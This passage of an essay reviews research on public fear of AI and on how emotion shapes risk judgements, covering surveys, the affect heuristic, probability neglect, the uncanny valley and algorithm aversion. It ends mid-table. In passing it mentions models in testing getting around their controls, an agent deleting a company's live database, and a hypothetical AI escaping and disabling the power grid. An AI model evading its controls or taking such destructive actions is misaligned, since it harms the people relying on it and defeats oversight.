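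The clinical evidence is limited. In a study of 217 Romanian adults that Jo cites, stress from AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms and 10% of the variation in depressive symptoms. The stress may have caused the symptoms, or people who were already anxious may have found the technology more stressful. Few studies have tested treatments for anxiety about AI in particular.

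### Fear of AI in six occupations

People may also fear AI in a particular job because they think it lacks the qualities the job needs. Dong, Conway and colleagues tested this idea in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* with 10,000 people, 500 in each country. The study covered AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

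Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each occupation should be. They then watched a one-minute video about AI and rated the extent to which AI could have each trait at its full potential. Finally, they rated how afraid they were of AI in each occupation, again from 0 to 100.

For each person and occupation, the researchers counted the traits on which the person thought AI could meet or exceed the occupation's requirement. Suppose a patient thinks a doctor should have a competence of 90 and a warmth of 80, and that AI could reach 95 on competence but only 40 on warmth. Competence would count as a match, but warmth would not. The number of matches can range from zero to eight.

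The researchers' preregistered prediction was correct: people with more matches were less afraid. But each extra match was associated with only about one point less fear out of 100, so the difference between no matches and eight would be about eight points. The number of matches accounted for 0.4% of the variation in fear, which makes it almost no help in predicting how afraid a given person will be. The link may be weak partly because the count treats AI that falls short by one point the same as AI that falls short by 60.

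Matches accounted for far more of the variation, 40%, when the researchers compared averages for each occupation in each country. Averaging over 500 people removes most individual quirks, such as a habit of choosing high numbers. But part of that 40% arose because people fear AI more in some jobs than in others. In every country, participants feared AI judges most or second most, and in 17 of the 20 they feared AI journalists least or second least. Once the researchers allowed for these differences between jobs, the share fell to 15%. They also had not registered the country comparison as a prediction, so it needs confirmation.

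Average fear was above 64 in the United States and below 53 in Japan. Dong and colleagues looked for links between fear and country characteristics such as wealth, religiosity and investment in AI, but found no statistically significant ones. With only 20 countries, they could easily have missed a moderate link. The trait-matching account also does not hold in Japan, China and Turkey, the three countries with the lowest fear, where more matches were not associated with less fear.

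Participants also tended to overestimate how afraid their compatriots were. The share who did so ranged from 51% in China to 64% in Nigeria. Offering some participants in two countries a reward for accuracy made no significant difference.

A fear based on missing traits can be fitting. If an AI judge were less fair than a human one, defendants would have good reason to fear it. But most participants had never seen AI do any of these jobs, so their ratings of its traits were largely guesses. Some may have rated AI as unfair because they were already afraid of it.

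### How academics and the public rated the same statements

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who had at least basic knowledge of AI. A journal published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*, but the detailed ratings here come from the 2024 preprint.

Each participant rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI will do or be in ten years. They rated how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they found it overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

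| In ten years, AI … | Likelihood, academics | Likelihood, public | Personal risk, academics | Personal risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| improves our health | 69 | 20 | −19 | 5 |

The academics thought human extinction and loss of control much less likely than the public did. The public's average answer for extinction was −20, which leans slightly towards "will not happen". The numbers are not probabilities, so −20 doesn't mean a 40% chance.

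The academics thought that criminal misuse and unfair treatment of some groups were both more likely and riskier than the public did. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, writes that the academics saw lower personal risks across the board, but this is true only of the average over all 71 statements.

Both groups also rated extinction as less of a personal risk than misuse by criminals, although hardly anything could be worse for a person. They presumably took into account how unlikely they thought extinction was. The ratings therefore mix probability with severity, as answers to many poll questions do.

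Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit in it, with a correlation of −0.64. Among the academics, the correlation was weaker, at −0.30. Something can be both risky and beneficial, as chemotherapy is. But if people judge both risk and benefit from a single feeling about AI, those who dislike it will rate it as riskier and less useful than those who like it. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, and it would produce a negative correlation like the ones found here.

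Other causes would produce the same correlation. Someone who thinks AI makes many mistakes will expect it to be both less useful for diagnosing illness and more dangerous, and can reach both conclusions without relying on feeling. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people may want their opinions to be consistent. Participants also quickly rated very short statements, which probably encouraged them to rely on a general impression. To show that feeling drives both judgements, researchers would have to change people's feelings and see whether their ratings change too.

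It is also uncertain whether the academics relied less on feeling. Their weaker correlation may mean that they judged risk and benefit more separately, or that their general views of AI varied less. When the researchers compared the 71 statements instead of individual people, statements rated as riskier tended to be rated as less beneficial, and the correlation was almost the same among the academics (−0.53) and the public (−0.52).

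The academics' opinions can't serve as a standard of truth. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and through addresses from journals and conferences, and asked them to pass the survey on. Only 57 of the 119 called themselves experts or recognised authorities, and half had five years' experience or less. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 academics would have rated the one about extinction. People who choose to work on AI may also have viewed it more favourably than most people do, even before they entered the field.

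Other AI experts are less worried than the public too. Communications of the ACM describes a 2025 comparison by Pew in which 15% of AI experts were more concerned than excited, while about half of the American public was. Agreement among experts is some evidence, especially about how present systems work. But researchers could check the judgments of Slovic's experts on nuclear power against death statistics, and no such statistics exist for human extinction. Knowing how to build a model also doesn't make someone good at forecasting how AI will affect society.

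The data are also old. Petrova notes that the survey took place in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT set off a surge of news coverage. When participants judged the next ten years, AI agents could not yet do long tasks on their own, and models under test had not yet got around their controls, as they did in 2026. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to what either group believes now.

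## Experiments on how emotion changes judgements of risk

The German survey couldn't show whether a single feeling shaped people's ratings of both AI's risks and its benefits, but experiments can test explanations of this kind. Most of these experiments concern older hazards, such as nuclear power, terrorism and disease. Other teams have replicated some of the famous results but have had little success with others.

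### The affect heuristic

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) invites readers to notice how quickly a feeling arrives with the word "treasure". People using the affect heuristic judge both the risk and the benefit of something by how they feel about it, which would make the two ratings move in opposite directions. In reality, risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

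If affect is a shortcut, people should rely on it more when they are hurried. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars and chemical plants. About half had roughly five seconds per item. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was in the predicted direction but, with so few students, only approached statistical significance.

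In the second and more important experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a paragraph about either the risk or the benefit of each, and rated them again. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph didn't mention benefits.

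Results varied a lot around these averages. The paragraphs moved the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The table gives the average change in people's rating of risk or benefit, whichever their text did not mention.

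| What the paragraph described | Prediction | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

The first three predictions held, but the last one failed. People who read about low benefits rated the benefits considerably lower, but they did not rate the risks higher. In the original experiment, low-benefit paragraphs about nuclear power and food preservatives had not raised perceived risk either, so the failure is probably not due to chance. Perhaps people feel little emotion when they learn of a limitation, such as that natural gas can't run a refrigerator. They may also realise that useless technologies are seldom dangerous.

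Efendic and colleagues warn that neither experiment demonstrated that the effect passed from one rating to the other through a change in feeling. People may instead hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Or they may infer benefit from risk, or the reverse, for example by concluding that engineers who make reactors safe must also be good at producing electricity. Efendic and colleagues also mention later research in which recalling examples influenced risk judgements more than affect did. The experiments do show that information about risk alone can change people's opinion of benefits, but feelings are only a plausible, unproven explanation.

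### Moods with an unrelated cause

In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper-style report of one person's death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. They gave higher estimates than people who had not read the report. A sad story raised estimates for unrelated risks about as much as for related ones, although Johnson and Tversky had expected a story about leukaemia to raise estimates mainly for leukaemia and similar diseases. A happy story lowered people's estimates.

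A single death gives a reader almost no information about national death rates, and none about deaths from other causes. The readers' gloom most likely influenced whatever they judged next, which makes this a case of incidental affect.

Other laboratories have found related effects with different designs. In *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, a stressful task unrelated to the risks in question raised participants' blood pressure and worsened their mood, and they then rated a risky situation as more stressful and more dangerous. *The Influencing Mechanism of Incidental Emotions on Risk Perception* reports that people in a negative emotional state overestimated risk, while those in a positive state assessed it more precisely.

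Feelings about one risk don't always affect judgements of others. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) compared Americans living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center with those living further away in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. The groups differed in how they judged the risk of terrorism, but not in how they judged routine risks such as other violent crime. If dread affected all judgements of risk, the groups should have differed on crime too. This was a survey rather than an experiment, though, and people who live near New York differ from other Americans in many ways.

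A mood also loses some of its influence when people know its cause. Västfjäll and colleagues describe research in which participants had to label their feeling as a specific emotion. This made them think about its cause, and the feeling stopped affecting their later judgements of their own well-being. Someone who blames chatbots for gloom caused by a sleepless night might therefore be less likely to blame them if asked how they had slept.

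### Fear and anger after September 2001

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner disputed the idea, suggested by Johnson and Tversky's result, that any bad mood makes the world look more dangerous. They argued that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, and anger with a sense of certainty and control, so the two should push judgements of risk in opposite directions. *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people responded more like happy people than like fearful ones.

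After the attacks of September 2001, Lerner's team tested this in a national survey of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Carnegie Mellon's *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism* explains that the researchers randomly assigned people to see either media stories meant to frighten them or stories meant to anger them. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that fear raised people's estimates of the risk and their plans for precautions, and anger lowered both. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap.

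These differences alone do not show whose estimates were more accurate. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that people, on average, put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20% and the average American's at 48%. Twenty per cent of the population would have been about 57 million people. Both the frightened and the angry participants guessed far too high, and the angry ones were closer to the truth only because anger happened to lower their estimates. In a country that underestimated a danger, the same effect would have made estimates less accurate.

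The 48% may not be a real estimate. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have shown that people often say "50%" to mean they have no idea.

In *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (2005), Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues returned to part of the sample a year later and again found that fear raised estimates and anger lowered them. They also found hindsight bias, as people failed to recognise that their judgements had changed over the year. Written estimates would therefore help people check whether their fear of AI has followed the evidence, because memory tends to make past estimates look more consistent with current ones than they were.

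Comparing frightened people with angry ones does not show which emotion changed their judgements. Mandel and Vartanian (2010), in *Bush v. Bin Laden*, added a neutral group. They showed 120 students in Toronto a clip from *The Silence of the Lambs* to frighten them, a clip from *My Bodyguard* to anger them, or a neutral film of abstract shapes. In what they believed was a separate study, the students then rated the threat posed by either George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden. The clips produced the intended emotions but made no significant difference to the ratings. With only about 20 students for each combination of film and leader, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Mandel and Vartanian also cite research that linked fear, but not anger, to higher estimates of risk, so the earlier gap between frightened and angry people may have come mostly from fear.

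The best check on Lerner and Keltner's work is Lu, Efendic and Feldman's *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (2025), which repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans and found mixed support. Participants reported how fearful, angry and happy they generally were, then compared their own chances of various events with other people's. Fearful people were more pessimistic overall and angry people more optimistic, as Lerner and Keltner had found. But for bad events alone, such as cancer or a car accident, angry people were about as pessimistic as fearful ones. Angry people's overall optimism came from good events, such as marrying someone wealthy. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to dangers.

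Lu and colleagues also found no link between fear and choosing safer options. They tested this with a version of a well-known puzzle about a deadly disease, and they suspect that the Covid-19 pandemic had changed how people thought about the puzzle. They didn't replicate the fourth study, the only one that tried to induce the emotions, so their replication can't show that fear changes judgements.

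Anger may also increase risk-taking more in men than in women. Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) found this difference in *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, which combined three experiments where the anger came from an unrelated source.

Across 68 samples totalling 9,544 people, fear and anxiety have an average correlation of about 0.22 with caution, meaning higher estimates of risk or fewer risky choices. The link is small to moderate and varies greatly between studies. The samples also include people who are anxious by temperament or have an anxiety disorder. Lu and colleagues cite pooled results on incidental emotion alone, meaning emotion unrelated to the decision, in which anger made people more willing to take risks but fear had no detectable effect on their decisions. A frightening film therefore probably has only a slight influence on what somebody decides about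 AI the next day.

### Probability neglect and the electric shock

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Other students answered the same question about a chance of losing $20. The table shows the median answers.

| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
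|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

When the chance of losing the money rises from 1% to 99%, the expected loss rises from 20 cents to $19.80. The students' payments to avoid it rose eighteenfold, which is roughly sensible. Their payments to avoid the shock rose by less than half for the same increase in probability. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but the students offered $7. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the thought of a shock produces dread at any probability above zero, and that the dread hardly changes as the probability rises.

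Sunstein applied this work to law in a 2002 article on probability neglect. In a small experiment of his own, he asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described plainly, students facing a risk of one in 100,000 offered on average about 2.7 times as much as those facing one in a million. When it was described gruesomely, they offered only about 1.8 times as much. Both responses were too small for a tenfold difference in risk, and emotion made students even less sensitive to it. Sunstein concluded that a vivid worst case can create public demand for rules against tiny risks, and that officials should generally respond with information. But he thought regulation could sometimes be justified because it relieved real distress.

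Later work has weakened the claim that emotion makes people less sensitive to probability. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010) pointed out that a student can multiply $20 by 1% but can't do the same calculation with an electric shock. They found that people also responded weakly to probability when the outcome was an object that arouses little emotion. Thorsten Pachur and colleagues (2014) found some support for the original account. Their participants chose between drugs with unpleasant side effects, and also between losses of money that they had judged equally bad. They paid less attention to the probabilities when choosing between drugs.

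In a companion experiment in the same 2001 paper, students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a large international project, repeated this experiment with more than 7,000 people and found a tiny difference in the opposite direction. It did not repeat the shock experiment. It seems safe to say that people respond too little to probability when an outcome is hard to value in money, but much less certain that strong feeling is the reason.

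### Payments for birds

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what their household would pay for covers on oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. Different groups read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Daniel Kahneman and others suggested that the number of birds made little difference because people picture one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and base their answer on how that picture makes them feel.

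This is the standard example of scope insensitivity, and it has serious critics. The economist Michael Hanemann noted that the questionnaire also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population. Respondents could reasonably have treated all three as negligible. The researchers had interviewed people in shopping centres. Exxon had paid for the work while fighting claims over a huge oil spill, and it stood to gain if such surveys looked unreliable. Richard Carson reviewed the wider literature in 1997 and found that payments rose with the size of the benefit in most studies.

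Payments don't have to rise in proportion to the number of birds, because a family that can spare $80 to save 2,000 may not have $8,000 to save 200,000. But a family that would pay the same amount in both cases is probably ignoring the number of birds.

Hsee and Rottenstreich returned to the subject in 2004 with a more direct test of emotion, asking people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. When dots represented the pandas, people offered clearly more for four than for one. When the researchers used cute photographs instead, the number made little difference. This suggests that emotion can make people care about a problem without making them more sensitive to its size. The two experiments are consistent with each other, but a large independent replication would be more convincing than a few studies by the researchers who proposed the theory.

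### Risk as feelings

In 2001 the economist George Loewenstein, Hsee and two other colleagues proposed a theory that ties many of these results together. Older theories of decision-making included only what Loewenstein called anticipated emotions, the ones people expect to feel about an outcome. A woman deciding whether to take a new job, for example, might consider how much she would regret it if the firm failed. Loewenstein added anticipatory emotions, the dread or anxiety she feels while deciding, and argued that these can influence her choice directly, even against her own assessment of the risk.

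A person's feelings about a risk can differ from her assessment of it because the assessment depends on probability and severity, while the feelings depend much more on how vividly she can picture the outcome, how soon it might happen and what has happened to her before. A visitor to a tall building may be certain that the glass floor will hold and still be unable to step onto it. *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* supports part of this account, since it found that people's mental images of a risk shaped their feelings about it, and that those feelings changed how risky they thought it was.

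The theory predicts too little fear of some dangers and too much of others. It implies that people will feel calm about a danger that is abstract, distant and new to everybody, however probable it is, which fits Carlsmith's early calm about AI. But the theory can explain almost any reaction after the fact. If someone who has read only technical papers is calm about AI, the explanation is that they find it hard to picture, and if someone who has watched *The Terminator* is afraid, it is that they find it easy to picture.

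### Reasons people may fear too little

Neil Weinstein (1980) asked students in New Jersey to compare their own chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves about 20% less likely than others to experience bad events and 15% more likely to experience good ones. Psychologists call this optimism bias. It appeared even in autumn 2001, when Americans were frightened of terrorism but put their own risk from it at less than half the average person's. They still greatly overestimated their own risk, so identifying one bias is little help in judging whether someone's overall estimate is too high or too low.

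Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) argued that much of the evidence for optimism bias could be a statistical artefact. If ten people in a hundred smoke and have a 30% chance of some disease, while the other 90 have a 2% chance, the average risk is 4.8%. Ninety people can then truthfully say that their risk is below average, and a researcher who allows only coarse answers may mistake this for wishful thinking. The comparison with other people doesn't apply to a disaster that would kill everybody, because everyone would face the same risk.

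People also find it hard to believe in what has never happened to them. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates found that Americans living on flood plains prepared for floods about as bad as the ones they remembered. Part of the explanation is that a person can easily go years without experiencing a rare event. Someone who lives for 20 years with a 1% yearly chance of a disaster has an 82% chance of not seeing one in that time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). In experiments by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004), people who learned about a gamble by trying it repeatedly gave too little weight to rare outcomes, while people who read the odds gave them too much. People who rely on experience may therefore underestimate a hazard that people who rely on frightening articles overestimate.

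Very large losses can also produce numbness. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked people to value an aid programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued it less when the camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked participants to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought the step from peace to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to extinction. More participants judged the second step worse when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term future that extinction would cut off. Thinking about the future may have corrected numbness, but the difference in answers may also reflect a disagreement about ethics, since some philosophers think that people who will never exist lose nothing.

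The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gathered many such findings in a 2008 survey of biases that could affect judgements about global risks. He used the flood plain findings to argue that people shouldn't expect intuition to warn them of human extinction, because nobody has experienced it. He also suspected that people switch to a different way of thinking when extinction comes up, so that someone who would never hurt a child may say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

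Yudkowsky was already convinced that advanced AI was dangerous, but some of the biases he lists can exaggerate the danger. In the conjunction fallacy, for example, people judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one, although adding details can never make it more likely. "An AI escapes" must be at least as likely as "an AI escapes, copies itself to a thousand computers and shuts down the power grid". Hardly any of the research he surveyed was about global risks. He was extrapolating from studies of floods, gambles and birds, and he could not say whether the biases, on balance, lead people to overestimate or underestimate global risks.

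### When emotion helps

People who feel less emotion don't necessarily judge risks better. In the 1990s Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but, after penalties, left players $250 worse off for every ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card and left players $250 better off. Healthy players moved to the better decks and began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one, apparently before they could explain why. Patients with damage to a part of the brain that links emotion to decisions did not develop this sweating response and kept choosing the bad decks.

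Finucane and colleagues drew on this work when they proposed the affect heuristic, which they describe as an efficient shortcut, not just a source of error. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found that they often knew which decks were better earlier than Bechara's team had thought, so the sweating may be less mysterious than it first seemed.

In a betting experiment by Baba Shiv and colleagues (2005), patients with damage to brain areas that handle emotion ended with more money than healthy players. Each person received $20 and 20 chances to bet $1 on a coin toss that paid $2.50 or nothing. A bet was worth $1.25 on average, so the best plan was to bet every time. The patients bet in about 84% of rounds and the healthy players in only about 58%, partly because the healthy players became cautious after losing.

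In the card game, the feelings players developed over dozens of draws reflected useful information about the decks. In the coin toss, everybody knew the odds from the start, so feeling bad about the last loss added no information. An experienced nurse who feels uneasy about a patient is like the card players, because her unease draws on earlier cases. A person who feels uneasy about human extinction has no such experience, so the feeling can only be as good as what he has read and thought.

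### Fear appeals

Health campaigns use fear, for instance by printing photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people to find out whether such messages work. On average they did, changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would respond more favourably than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time.

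Fear appeals worked better when they also told people that they could do something effective, and when they asked for a single action, such as getting a test, instead of a lasting change of habits. Tannenbaum's team found no conditions in which the appeals backfired, contrary to a common belief that fear stops people from acting.

Nearly all these campaigns concerned real dangers with known remedies. A frightening message about something harmless might persuade people just as well, so the result is not evidence that fear makes people's judgements of risk more accurate. It also gives limited guidance on AI catastrophe, where the public has no equivalent of the single test.

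### From familiar hazards to an unprecedented one

Nobody has shown that feelings distort judgement more when the hazard is new, though that would be a natural guess. Lerner and Keltner thought that emotion would matter most for ambiguous events, and Lu and colleagues at first found this for fear, whose link with pessimism was more than twice as strong for the events that the original study had classed as ambiguous. But when they reclassified the events using their own participants' ratings, the difference for fear disappeared, while anger still mattered only for the ambiguous ones. Ambiguous events also need not be new, since the most ambiguous items on the list were familiar events such as doubling one's income.

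The judgements in these experiments could also be checked against a known risk. Researchers could say that Americans overestimated terrorism in 2001 because they could count the victims afterwards, and Rottenstreich and Hsee could call a response to a 1% chance excessive because they had set the probability themselves. An experiment might show that a frightening video raises people's estimates of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 6%, but it couldn't show whether the higher estimates were more accurate, because the true probability is unknown.

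The weak response to numbers should carry over best to AI, since it appeared with birds, cancers and refugees, and doesn't depend on emotion being the cause. Most of these experiments showed each person only one version of the question, and people usually pay more attention to a number when they can compare it with another. Someone who says she would support a one-year pause in AI development to avoid a 10% chance of catastrophe can ask herself whether she would also support it at 1%, and at 0.1%. If her answer never changes, she should work out whether she thinks the stakes are that high or has stopped paying attention to the number.

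## Experiments on what raises or lowers fear of AI

Researchers have also run experiments on responses to AI itself, randomly assigning people to see different robots, chatbots or news stories. Most of these experiments measure unease, trust or perceived risk, either alongside fear or instead of it, and one can rise while another falls.

### Machines that seem to feel

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, but only up to a point. People find a robot that looks almost human eerie, and Mori called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, argued that a humanlike face is unsettling because it leads people to think the robot has a mind. They distinguished between agency, the capacity to plan, act and control oneself, and experience, the capacity to feel things such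 as pain, hunger and fear.

In their first experiment, people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar that showed either its humanlike face or only the wiring at its back. On a scale from 1 to 5, unease averaged 1.77 among those who saw the face and 1.32 among the others. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar was more capable of feeling, but no more capable of planning.

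To find out whether unease depends on a face at all, Gray and Wegner then asked 45 people to read about an imaginary supercomputer.

| Description of the computer | Average unease (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, but very powerful | 1.22 |
| Able to plan ahead, control itself and act independently | 1.36 |
| Able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 3.27 |

Gray and Wegner's explanation is that people expect machines to act but not to feel. With only about 15 readers for each description, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. In a series of online experiments, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) also found that robots able to feel seemed eerier than robots able to plan. But their participants found planning robots eerier than robots that were just tools, which Gray and Wegner had not found.

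Unease of this kind is a poor guide to danger. The supercomputer's ability to plan and act independently hardly bothered the people who read about it, yet that ability is what worries people who fear a loss of control. The agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 did not need feelings to do so. But Gray and Wegner asked only how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out people felt, so some may have judged the planning computer dangerous without finding it creepy.

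### The disputed uncanny valley

Researchers still disagree about whether the uncanny valley exists. Diel, Weigelt and Macdorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, combined 72 studies and found a large effect of about one standard deviation. Mara, Appel and Gnambs, in *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, combined 49 studies with 3,556 participants. They found that people liked robots more as human-likeness rose from low to medium, but too few of the robots looked highly human to show whether liking then fell. Mara and colleagues included only studies of real robots, seen in person or in photographs and videos, and excluded virtual characters. The evidence for the valley seems stronger for artificial faces on a screen than for machines that people are likely to meet.

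It is also unclear whether a machine's apparent feelings matter more than its looks. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which appearance often had the stronger effect. Descriptions of a machine's feelings made almost no difference when people could also see it.

Jang and colleagues varied both in an experiment with 193 Korean students, who had a scripted conversation with an AI counsellor called Cure. Some students saw a photograph of a woman beside Cure's messages and others saw a faceless robot. When the conversation turned to a subject such as academic stress, Cure either gave facts, described a painful experience it had heard about from someone else, or described the experience and the bad feelings as its own.

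With the robot picture, students' average closeness rating rose from 3.25 out of 7 when Cure gave only facts to 4.21 when it described someone else's pain, then fell when it claimed the pain as its own. With the photograph, students generally felt closer the more deeply Cure confided. The results for trust were similar. However, only about 30 students saw each version, and the researchers had removed 21 participants from the version with the robot picture and someone else's pain because a suspicious batch of responses had arrived in a short time. That reason is plausible, but the removals affected the version in which closeness peaked, and the researchers had not preregistered the study. Another team should repeat the study before anyone relies on the pattern.

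### How people can be uneasy and less careful at once

A customer may find it creepy that her bank's chatbot has a name, a face and a sense of humour, yet follow its advice more readily because it seems to understand her. She is uneasy about what the chatbot is, but how cautiously she treats its advice depends on whether she thinks it is right.

*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* describes experiments in which people played two games with bots. In one, they decided how much to give a bot, and in the other, how much to entrust to it in the hope of a return. Seeing a bot as able to feel made people more generous to it, and seeing it as able to plan made them trust it more. Signs of feeling may therefore make a chatbot creepier but also make people kinder to it, which a fraudster could exploit.

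*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reports an experiment on anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to things that aren't human. The researchers randomly assigned 1,256 people to one of eight versions of a chatbot that recommended an investment. Each version had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a code number, and either a friendly or a machinelike writing style. The friendly style did most to make the chatbot seem human, and the name did almost nothing. But none of these features had a detectable direct effect on how much people trusted the chatbot.

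People who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more and thought it more competent, and people who thought it competent rated the investment as less risky. Yet among people who trusted it equally, those who saw it as more human rated the investment as slightly riskier. Participants who said they knew little about finance showed mainly the link to lower perceived risk, while those who said they knew a lot showed mainly the link to higher perceived risk. Both links were small. On seven-point scales, rating the chatbot as one point more human went with a change of less than a fifth of a point in perceived risk.

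These links are correlations, because Reani and colleagues randomly assigned the designs but could not assign people's impressions of them. Someone who trusts easily may see more humanity in any chatbot. The researchers also write in their abstract that emotional trust reduced perceived risk, but in their regressions it was associated with slightly higher perceived risk, if anything. One feature could plausibly both raise unease and lower caution, but the evidence for these effects comes from separate experiments, and the best test would measure both in the same people.

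### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) studied what people do after they see a machine make mistakes. In several of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do on their course. They could earn a bonus for accuracy and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including some errors, chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

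*The psychology behind our anxiety toward black box algorithms* (Jones, 2026) suggests that people feel more let down by a machine's error than by a person's because they expect machines to be logical and impartial. Participants in the 2015 experiments only had to pick a forecaster, so they may not have been afraid at all. But avoiding the model was a measurable mistake, because it was more accurate and avoiding it reduced their chance of a bonus.

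Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found nearly the opposite. They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. This "algorithm appreciation" weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living relied less on the algorithm than others did, which made their estimates less accurate.

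The two findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. People may start with high expectations of a machine and then lower them too far after seeing it fail. If so, reports of AI errors could push people from too little caution to too much. However, neither team studied anything as dangerous as the harms people fear most from AI.

Dietvorst's team also found a way to reduce algorithm aversion. In experiments published in 2018, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. Their own forecasts improved because the algorithm was more accurate than they were. Offering the same control over a bad algorithm might persuade people to trust it when they shouldn't.

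### Trust in news about AI

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment that compared responses to AI with responses to other science. The experiment randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read three short passages about either AI or other research. Both sets covered language, medicine and dating. The AI passages covered GPT-4's language skills, software that detects cervical cancer in images, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The others covered how babies learn language, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of romantic love.

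People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields. Nikolova and Angrisani then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this effect came through fear. They estimated how much more afraid the AI passages made people and multiplied this by how strongly fear was linked to lower trust. The gaps in the table are in standard deviations.

| Field | Gap in trust between AI and other science | Part linked to fear | Share of the gap |
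|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.75 | 0.12 | 16% |
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.02 | 7% |
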